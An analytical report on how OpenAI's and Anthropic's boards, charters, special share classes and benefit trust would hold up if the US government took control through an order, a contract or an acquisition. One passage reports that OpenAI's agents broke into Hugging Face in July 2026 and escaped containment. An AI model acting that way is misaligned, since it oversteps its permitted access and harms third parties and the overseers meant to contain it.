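# What would happen to the boards, charters and benefit trusts of frontier AI companies if a government took over

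## Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic, and three ways a government could take over

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Both sell products and raise money from investors, but neither leaves the choice of its directors to those investors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial interest in the company, elects most of them. These arrangements mainly guard against investors pressing for profit at the expense of safety. It is far from clear that the foundation or the trust could resist a government that wanted control of the technology, or that anyone could go to court on their behalf.

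On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had just argued for public ownership of half of each large AI company. By 30 October the journalist Spencer Ackerman was calling for outright nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

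### Boards, stockholders, certificates and trusts

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who put money into it. Its board of directors oversees it and picks the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Stockholders (or shareholders) own the shares, and ordinarily they elect the directors and can remove them. As Anthropic pointed out when it announced its trust in 2023, only stockholders have these rights and the right to sue directors. Customers and the general public have none of them, however much the company's decisions affect them.

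A company's founders create it by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state. The certificate sets out the classes of shares and the powers of each class. One class can carry a claim on profits but no vote, another can carry votes but no claim on profits, and a single share can carry the power to elect most of a board. OpenAI and Anthropic both make heavy use of this flexibility. Lawyers often call the certificate a "charter", but it is different from the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles from 2018 that has no such legal role.

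A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. PBC status lets directors weigh the public's interests, but the public has very little power over the directors. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023 and gave it as its reason for adding a trust.

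In a trust, trustees hold property under binding instructions, usually for particular people who can sue if the trustees misuse it. In a purpose trust, they hold it for a purpose instead. The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its purpose matches Anthropic's, and its key asset is a special share in the company. The LTBT and the OpenAI Foundation are both mission bodies, entities that hold power over a company for the sake of its purpose.

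### Who appoints whom

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This power comes from special voting rights, not the size of the foundation's investment. When the present structure took effect in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. Only the foundation can appoint directors, but its right to remove them is not exclusive, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised the restructuring. The two boards also have largely the same members. At the outset every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI undertook to move one more director off the company's board within a year. In 2026 the foundation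 announced two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, for both boards. This overlap matters a good deal for a takeover, because officials who won over or frightened that one group would have few other directors to deal with.

At Anthropic the trustees elect and remove the "Class T" directors, who make up a majority of the board. Other stockholders elect the rest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of the company's first public sale of shares, says that a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counts seven board seats shortly before that filing, four of them chosen by the trustees and one of those four vacant. The trustees'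 appointments include Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The trustees have no direct authority over management, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that they could dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, only through the directors. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and under the 2023 design the trustees elect their own successors.

### An order, a contract or a purchase

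Dividing government takeovers by method is more useful here than dividing them by degree of ownership, because a government can get what it wants from a company without owning any of it. Public argument about government control has mostly been about ownership. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), which opposes such control, distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, where the state owns the company outright, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing.

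One method is a **compulsion order**, a binding government instruction that leaves the company's ownership unchanged. Suppose a federal department orders Anthropic to deliver its strongest model within ten days, without the contract terms and trained refusals that keep customers from using it for, say, mass surveillance. The trustees still elect directors, the directors still run the company, and the certificate of incorporation stays the same. The board has lost its discretion over only one decision, but possibly the one the whole structure exists for. The trustees could dismiss directors who complied, but the replacements would face the same order.

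In a **contract takeover**, a government gains control of a company as its customer or funder, through contract terms, threats or the company's dependence on it. Suppose that OpenAI earns a third of its revenue from federal agencies, and officials propose adding a clause to every contract that lets agencies use the models for any lawful purpose and requires an official to approve each new model before its release. If OpenAI refuses, the agencies will stop buying and will press their other suppliers to drop OpenAI too. The directors weigh the loss and vote to sign. Nobody has ordered them to, and the minutes record a free decision by the proper body. This route is the hardest to recognise because every large customer bargains over terms. It becomes a takeover only when the company can no longer realistically refuse, and reasonable people will disagree about when that is.

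An **acquisition** is the transfer of a company's shares, assets or management powers to the government or another owner. For example, Congress could pass a law moving OpenAI Group's models, computing contracts and staff to a new federal agency, with compensation to follow. The foundation might then keep all its rights over a company that no longer owned anything. Alternatively, Congress could leave the assets in place and create a conservatorship, in which a public agency takes over the powers of the directors and shareholders.

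Buying shares may achieve much less. Anthropic's Class A shares, the kind on offer to the public, will together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but no vote on the trust's directors. A government could own all of them and still be unable to choose the board. Nor could it choose the board with a smaller holding, such as the 5% stakes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly suggested AI companies might place in a government-run fund. To gain control with a stake of that size, the government would need something like a golden share, which carries veto or appointment rights out of proportion to the investment. Anthropic told prospective investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer (a public bid to buy shares directly from shareholders) more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders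 to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. That is a real defence against a bidder who has to buy control, but a legislature can change the rules for gaining it.

The three methods also overlap. Officials who can credibly threaten an order may never need to issue one, and a company that has come to depend on a federal contract may agree to sell.

### What would decide whether a structure holds

Four questions distinguish a structure that would constrain a government from one that would only survive on paper. A convenient test case is the agreement that OpenAI's nonprofit signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 (California Department of Justice, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). The attorney general agreed not to object to the company's restructuring, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return.

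The memorandum binds only the attorney general and the nonprofit, not any federal department. A certificate of incorporation binds the company, its directors and its shareholders, so a government that bought shares would take them with their existing limits. A government that issued an order without buying shares would not be bound by the certificate. *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's filing, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if the trust's share passed to someone not bound by the company's mission. That rule would not stop the new holder from replacing the directors with people who interpret "public benefit" to suit the holder.

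*Who has standing to enforce it?* Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim, and a rule that nobody has standing to enforce is closer to a statement of intent. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the state's attorney general can sue. In Delaware, the home state of OpenAI's nonprofit, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In practice, then, enforcement on their behalf rests largely with two state officials. Whether either would sue over a federal takeover depends as much on politics as on law.

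Federal law could override these protections because they all rest on state law. Delaware law governs the certificates and the trust, and a California court would hear disputes under the memorandum. Under the United States Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Whether the protections survived would therefore depend largely on whether the government had acted within its powers and how far the conflict extended. For example, a lawful order to hand over a model might override any duty the directors had to withhold it without affecting the trustees' right to elect directors.

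A rule that survives a change of control offers little protection if the new controller can rewrite it. OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell its material assets, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but it allows time to prepare a lawsuit. It applies only when the nonprofit is about to consent, so a government that seized the company without asking would apparently not trigger it. Anthropic's 2023 design allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust and its powers even if the trustees objected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the new filing to mean that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees join them. On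 that reading, officials who wanted to remove the trust as an obstacle could persuade or pressure the founders and employees instead of the trustees.

How much each question matters depends on the method of takeover. If the government issues an order, federal displacement is almost the only question that matters, because ownership hasn't changed and no new controller can rewrite the governing documents. In a contract takeover, the board has agreed to the terms, so it is hard to find someone who can point to a legal duty and has standing to sue over it. After an acquisition, the power to rewrite the governing documents is likely to matter most.

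### What documents, law and history can show

The companies' own documents are the best evidence of who has the formal power to appoint, veto or amend, but only where the companies have published them. According to loops, the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust was still private in early October 2026, as was a voting agreement that might limit how the trustees choose directors. Statutes and court decisions show what the law permits a government, and the directors who face it, to do, but not whether an official would use a power or whether a director with lawful grounds to refuse would dare to.

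The only guide to that is practice, which often departs from the documents. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its power to remove Altman as chief executive, but he later returned to the post, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In late 2026 the directors of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed their chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reinstated him less than two weeks later, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The government had no stake in Nvidia at the time. A reader of the two companies' certificates could have learned who had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but not whether the dismissal would last.

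Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, a critic of OpenAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since nothing showed that it had ever made the for-profit company follow its values. That seems too strong, given that the nonprofit's board once removed the chief executive. But the removal was reversed, even without pressure from a government.

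## What OpenAI's documents give its nonprofit foundation

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal power over the business in November 2023 than it has now. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it controlled the for-profit arm's management, which is more than the power to choose the arm's directors. Under OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015), the nonprofit was a non-stock corporation, so no stockholders could vote out its directors. Microsoft and other investors had put billions of dollars into the for-profit arm without getting a vote on who ran it.

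The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, nearly all the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Some investors considered suing the board, according to a Reuters report that Not For Private Gain cites. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

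The directors lost because most of OpenAI's value lay in employees who could resign and in computing power that Microsoft supplied, and the board had no legal control over either. No court found that the board had overstepped its powers.

Officials who wanted to bypass the foundation today could use the same pressures, for instance by warning investors that federal contracts depended on a different board. The employees' leverage might also work against the officials, because a federal agency that took over OpenAI against its staff's wishes would have the existing models but could lose many of the people who knew how to build the next ones. That risk would deter officials who wanted a long research programme much more than those who wanted one particular model by the end of the month.

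Audacy reported that the crisis set off OpenAI's effort to restructure. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation at least since that month, whatever the nonprofit formally controlled. The board failed to enforce its most important decision. The episode is weaker evidence about smaller decisions, such as delaying a product, because staff and investors have less reason to revolt over them.

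### Class N stock and the foundation's stake

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, which replaced the old ownership claims on the business with new ones. The foundation received ordinary shares and a separate class called Class N common stock, which carries its power to appoint and remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited bid from Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. The foundation's main power may therefore have begun partly as a takeover defence.

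The memorandum that the California Department of Justice signed with the foundation lists what OpenAI Group may not do without the foundation's written approval:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its certificate that states its mission
- agree to sell its material assets, or to a "deemed liquidation event", a term that usually covers mergers and other deals that hand control to a new owner
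- issue more Class N stock
- create shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for Class B common stock
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

A golden share that let the Treasury name a director would apparently need the foundation's consent. A share that carried only vetoes, such as over foreign sales or new model launches, would fall outside the clause on director-voting shares, so the foundation could block it only if it harmed the Class N holder disproportionately. Ordinary customer contracts are not on the list of actions that need the foundation's consent, so OpenAI Group could concede a great deal to a federal agency by contract without asking the foundation, unless the matter counted as one of safety and security.

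Holders of two-thirds of the shares can also remove directors, but stockholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Those other stockholders held 74% of the equity when the recapitalisation closed, so if every share carried one vote, removing a director against the foundation's wishes would have required the votes of about 90% of their shares. A government that bought two-thirds of the shares could remove at most three directors a year from a board of nine, and the foundation would choose their replacements.

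Fortune (2026) described the foundation as having "ceded 74% control", which conflates the right to appoint directors with the right to a share of the profits. The foundation's equity stake rose in the recapitalisation. Before then, it reportedly held about 2%, plus a right to all profits above the caps on what investors could earn. It gave up that right and received 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion. By September 2026 the holding was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

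The foundation's percentage has probably fallen since. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. If the foundation bought none of the new shares, that round alone would have cut its stake to about 22%. Dilution doesn't affect its right to appoint directors, but it makes it slightly easier for the other shareholders to reach the two-thirds needed to remove them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Mowshowitz had argued a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with over half of the shares. That would have been enough to block any removal.

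The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive further shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. The warrant also gives officials a way to pressure the foundation, because most of the foundation's wealth now depends on the share price of a company that the government could badly damage.

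Of the powers the nonprofit has lost, its authority over artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably matter most in a government takeover. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It had previously reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded it. Under those terms, a government that wanted to license OpenAI's AGI would have had to deal with the nonprofit. Now it can deal with the company, and the foundation can intervene only by replacing directors or through its safety committee.

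### The committee that can halt a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI Group to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. The California memorandum also requires a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's authority is the foundation's most direct power over the models, because the committee can use it without replacing any director.

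Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reports that he said the committee had formally requested the delay of models twice and had held up others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. This is some evidence against Weissman's description of the nonprofit's control as illusory, although the company may have accepted the delays because it lost little by them. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. If that is how he sees the foundation, it is hard to be confident that he would lead it in a dispute with a federal department.

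The scope of the approval right is unclear. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority, and it has not explained what it counts as "safety and security". If an agency wanted a model without its safeguards for use on classified networks, the committee could treat this as a dangerous deployment. The company could reply that delivering a model to one customer is not a release, and that the customer's use of it is a matter of national policy. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

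The foundation and the company are the only parties to the contract, and largely the same people direct both. If the company ignored the committee, the foundation could sue, but most of its directors would be suing a company they also direct. The two parties could also agree to weaken the contract. OpenAI must promptly send California's attorney general any material amendment and give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but neither rule requires the attorney general's approval.

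The committee also depends on what the company tells it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own systems were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of earlier failures to contain the agents. It also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time directors have their own staff. A part-time committee without its own staff might hear of a secret government order late, or not at all.

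The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. He is the second foundation director, after Kolter, without a seat on the company's board, and attends its meetings only as a non-voting observer. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates frontier models, and will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters in that job. Recusal deals with ordinary conflicts of interest, but it would help less if the Commerce Department, which houses the center, tried to take control of OpenAI's models, because he would have obligations to both sides.

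### The commitments to California and Delaware

Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained. Some concern control and safety. OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' other duties, and to have a majority of independent directors on the company's board. The company must report publicly each year on progress towards its mission. It must also give the foundation free access to its research, models and staff where the foundation reasonably needs them. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties, and the company's own chief compliance officer helps deliver that training.

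None of the 28 numbered paragraphs of the California memorandum mentions nationalisation, federal ownership or a government order. Neither does the list of commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice published. The attorneys general were negotiating to keep investors' interests from displacing a charity's purpose.

The California memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if the attorney general and the foundation both agree in writing. This is fairly strong protection against a new controller of the foundation who wants to end it. But a later attorney general might agree to end it, as might a sitting one under enough political pressure.

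The terms on control are easier to escape. The foundation keeps its sole right to appoint directors, and its approval rights, only while it holds the Class N stock, and the memorandum lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up that stock. If officials persuaded or frightened the board's members, the board could give up control without amending the memorandum. It would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice if this meant consenting to a change of control, and its members would still owe duties to the mission. They might well claim to be serving the mission, for example by arguing that the government could guard the models better.

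Both attorneys general agreed not to object as long as OpenAI met the conditions, and both reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". A private person would need permission to act in their place. Musk applied to California's attorney general for relator status, which lets a private party sue in the state's name, but the attorney general turned him down, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court filing in Musk's case.

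A willing attorney general could ask a California judge to order the foundation to withhold its consent to a sale, but the judge could not order a federal agency to return a model it had lawfully taken.

### The OpenAI Charter

The OpenAI Charter sets out principles on broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. It is the only one of these documents that directly addresses who should hold the power AGI might bring.

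OpenAI declared in the Charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, and a court would probably struggle to apply one owed to everybody. The nearest enforceable version is in the California memorandum, under which the foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries. If a federal department wanted OpenAI's best model for American use only, the directors could argue that consenting would breach those duties, because the mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity. They could also defend consenting by arguing that American control was the most likely way to keep AGI safe for everyone. A judge would probably be reluctant to choose between these arguments.

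OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. A government with sole control of the most capable models would have a great deal of power, so this promise is the closest thing in OpenAI's documents to a rule against a takeover. Whether a takeover would break the promise depends largely on what "unduly" means. Most people accept that governments should have sole control of some dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's directors could reasonably treat AGI the same way if courts and elections constrained the government.

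OpenAI's promise to stop competing could make a takeover easier. In its Charter, OpenAI undertook to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. A government programme could qualify, as could a rival company. Suppose that the Department of Energy pooled several companies' computing power in a national AGI project, and that OpenAI's directors judged the project careful and well-intentioned. The Charter would give them a reason to help without being ordered to. That reason would not apply if they thought the project reckless, although the officials who wanted their help might press them to think otherwise.

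According to Not For Private Gain, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026 with this promise intact, but OpenAI had given little public indication of how it now regarded the promise. OpenAI did not put the promise in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it is therefore not legally binding on the company.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware both included the Charter in their conditions, but they require different things. California requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Delaware requires the company to use those principles. Delaware's attorney general would therefore have the stronger case if OpenAI ignored them, although they are general enough that OpenAI could defend a wide range of conduct as consistent with them.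 A member of the public would have no evident way to sue.

Both states also identify the Charter by its web address. If OpenAI changed the text at that address, its lawyers could argue that the conditions now referred to the new version, and the attorneys general could reply that they had bargained for the old one. Someone who controlled OpenAI could probably rewrite the Charter without asking a court first. Federal law would rarely need to displace the Charter, because it gives few people a right that could obstruct the government.

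### How a government could get past these documents

A federal order to deliver a model would go to OpenAI Group, and nothing on the list of approvals would require the company to ask the foundation before complying. The committee could object under its contract, but a valid federal order would override any conflicting term.

On paper, OpenAI's documents give more protection against a contract takeover. OpenAI Group's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A board that dropped a safeguard to keep federal revenue would break that rule unless it could give another reason. Delaware law on directors' duties complicates this considerably. The foundation and the attorneys general are the most likely to object. But the foundation's directors would mostly be judging their own decision, and an attorney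 general would have to show that the foundation had failed in its duties by letting the decision stand.

Officials who wanted lasting control would do best to take the Class N stock. The memorandum refers to rights of the "holder" of that stock, so those rights seem to pass with the shares. A federal statute that transferred only the Class N stock could let the government choose the whole board without touching any investor's ordinary shares. The foundation would keep its stake of 26% or less and any claim to compensation. The California conditions that protect the foundation's control would lapse by their own terms, because it would no longer hold the Class N stock.

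A government that replaced the foundation as holder of the stock would also inherit most of the power to rewrite the company's rules, and could approve a change to the company's mission. The memorandum requires the foundation to warn California's attorney general of such a change, but the government would not have made that promise.

### The lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk's lawsuit had not changed OpenAI's structure by September 2026, four months after Kolter's testimony. The foundation still held its Class N stock, and Not For Private Gain had recorded no amendments to the company's certificate since the restructuring.

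A stock market listing could change more. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission but had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). SmartAsset reports that Altman has since suggested a listing before 2027 is unlikely. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in the autumn that he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

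A public listing would not by itself remove the foundation's powers. The foundation would have to approve any amendment that weakened the Class N stock, and California's attorney general would have to receive notice of it. But underwriters and large investors often press for simpler control before a sale, and most of the directors who would have to refuse them on the foundation's behalf also want the listing to succeed. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive. A public registration statement would probably have to describe these arrangements in more detail than OpenAI has so far.

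Issuing new shares would dilute the foundation's stake further. The proposed 5% government stake might also reduce it, but OpenAI has not said whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, which could include the foundation's. If the whole 5% came from the foundation, its stake would fall from about 22% to about 17%, and other investors' stakes would not change.

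## What Anthropic's documents give its trust and founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share, which carries no claim on profits or assets. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust therefore has no investment that anyone could dilute or threaten, and issuing new shares cannot weaken the trustees' vote. But the co-founders will also have a special share, and they may be able to overrule the trust.

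The trust's rules became public only when Anthropic filed for its listing on 26 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counts 33 exhibits in the filing. They include five charter and bylaw documents, the trust agreement (Exhibit 99.1) and the founders' agreement (Exhibit 99.2).

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic will have five classes of common stock once it lists. Anthropic describes their voting rights on the cover of its prospectus.

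| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
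| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Class N is the class of Anthropic stock with the fewest votes. It is unrelated to OpenAI's Class N stock, which lets the OpenAI Foundation choose directors.

The trust has little power beyond choosing directors. Its share has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, so the trustees could not use it to vote down a merger. They would have to rely on the directors they had chosen to refuse the deal before it reached stockholders. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German from shortly before the filing, credited the trust with the power to block important decisions. But Anthropic describes no such veto on the cover, and the article may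 have meant only the trust's control of the board majority. The OpenAI Foundation has more direct power over decisions, because OpenAI Group needs its written approval for a list of specific actions.

The OpenAI Foundation also has a safety committee that can halt a release, whereas Anthropic's safety and risk committee belongs to the company's own board. Its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. A new board majority could ordinarily change who sits on such a committee, so it offers little separate protection once someone else controls the board.

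The founders vote their Class F share as a block. Financial Express explains that each continuing founder has one vote within Founder LLC, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority decides. Four people can therefore direct 50.1% of the general votes, and two could do so if only three founders remained.

This power doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, and the Class F share would still carry 50.1% afterwards. Giving the equity away might make them harder to pressure, since a government that drove down the share price would hurt them less.

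### What a government could get by buying shares

If the Treasury bought a tenth of the Class A shares, it would have 4.99% of the votes on general matters (0.10 × 49.9%). If it bought 5% of them, it would have about 2.5%. The Treasury could not elect a director against the founders' wishes with either holding, because the Class F share carries a majority by itself. Even if the Treasury bought every Class A share, it would have 49.9% of the votes and the founders could still outvote it.

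It could not buy every Class A share without the founders' cooperation anyway. Financial Express lists holdings for the seven founders at the end of September that total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options and other awards, and some shares that Dario Amodei votes but does not own. Rijo found that two charities have given Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares.

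Buying out a business partner would help a government only slightly more. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated third party, so the Treasury would acquire votes that the seller never had. Amazon, for example, has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. If Amazon holds Class N stock and sold it all to the Treasury, the Treasury would become a large voting shareholder, but its votes would fall within the same 49.9%.

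The special shares would be much more useful to a government than anything on sale. The general votes elect only the directors whom the trust does not choose, which is three of the seven by loops's count. A government that could vote the Class F share would have 50.1% of the general votes but only a minority of the board. The Class T share carries no general votes, but whoever lawfully votes it controls the company, even without owning any of its profits, because they can elect four of the seven directors, and those four can replace the chief executive.

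### Suppliers with few votes and a lot of influence

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have influence over Anthropic that the share classes do not reflect. Their cloud marketplaces brought in about 48% of its revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and all three sell competing models. They also supply computing power, for which Anthropic has committed about $114.5 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon Web Services and $44.9 billion to Microsoft Azure over periods of up to ten years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*.

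Some of these contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computing power. If officials persuaded large customers to leave, Anthropic's revenue would fall but much of its computing bill would stay the same. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so lost sales could also cost Anthropic funding.

This makes a contract takeover easier than you would expect from the voting rights. Officials who could not outvote the founders might warn the cloud companies that their own federal business was at risk unless Anthropic accepted new terms. Anthropic has some ability to refuse. International Business Times reports that Anthropic had about $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year. It could probably survive the loss of one large customer for years, but a joint withdrawal by its suppliers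 would be much harder to survive, because it cannot run its models without their chips.

### The trustees

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) names the four trustees in late October. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology.

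The fifth seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee only since January, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, but one who hoped for a job there might hesitate to oppose its managers.

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, as Anthropic explained when it announced Cuéllar's appointment. The government has no formal part in the choice, but it does have informal routes of influence. The trust's independence rules deal with money invested in Anthropic, and several trustees have had long careers in or near government. That experience might help them judge whether an official's demand was lawful and who in Washington could get it withdrawn, but it might also make them more willing to accept a claim that national security required compliance. Their biographies don't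 show which effect would matter more.

If the trustees decide by majority, officials would need to win over three people to determine who fills four board seats. Who can remove a trustee matters just as much. If only fellow trustees could, officials would still need those three, but if Anthropic's board or founders could, officials could try to win them over instead.

Unlike OpenAI's two boards, the trust and Founder LLC have no members in common. Officials who had persuaded one group would still have to deal with the other, which had promised them nothing. This is an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement as long as neither group can remove the other.

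One of the trust's four seats on Anthropic's board was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by other stockholders. The trustees could fill the seat, but until they did, their directors could not outvote the others. A government that wanted a quick decision would find such a board easier to deal with.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The stages depended on dates and on how much money the company had raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. An earlier certificate of incorporation set the last stage at 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came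 first. Anthropic has since raised $141.1 billion.

The 2023 design had three routes for changing the trust. One bypassed the trustees, and Anthropic called it a failsafe. This was defensible because nobody had tried such a trust before, and trustees who chose their own successors might have become careless or unreasonable with no one able to correct them. But the trustees' job was to resist investors when safety and profit conflicted, and the failsafe let investors overrule them if enough investors agreed.

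Before the trust's terms were public, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

The same website then published *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, whose author had obtained the certificate and its past versions from the State of Delaware. Changing the provisions on the trust required a vote that met the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could meet it in one of two ways:

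- separate votes by several groups of shareholders, including 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred stock (preferred stock is the kind investors usually receive in private funding rounds)
- a single vote in which holders of 85% of the voting power agreed, without counting the trust's own share or non-voting preferred stock

A few dissatisfied investors could not have met these thresholds. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* treats the absence of anything worse as slightly reassuring but maintains that the earlier concerns still stand in some form. That seems fair, because a high threshold protects the trust from a divided group of stockholders but not from a government threat that frightens nearly all of them at once.

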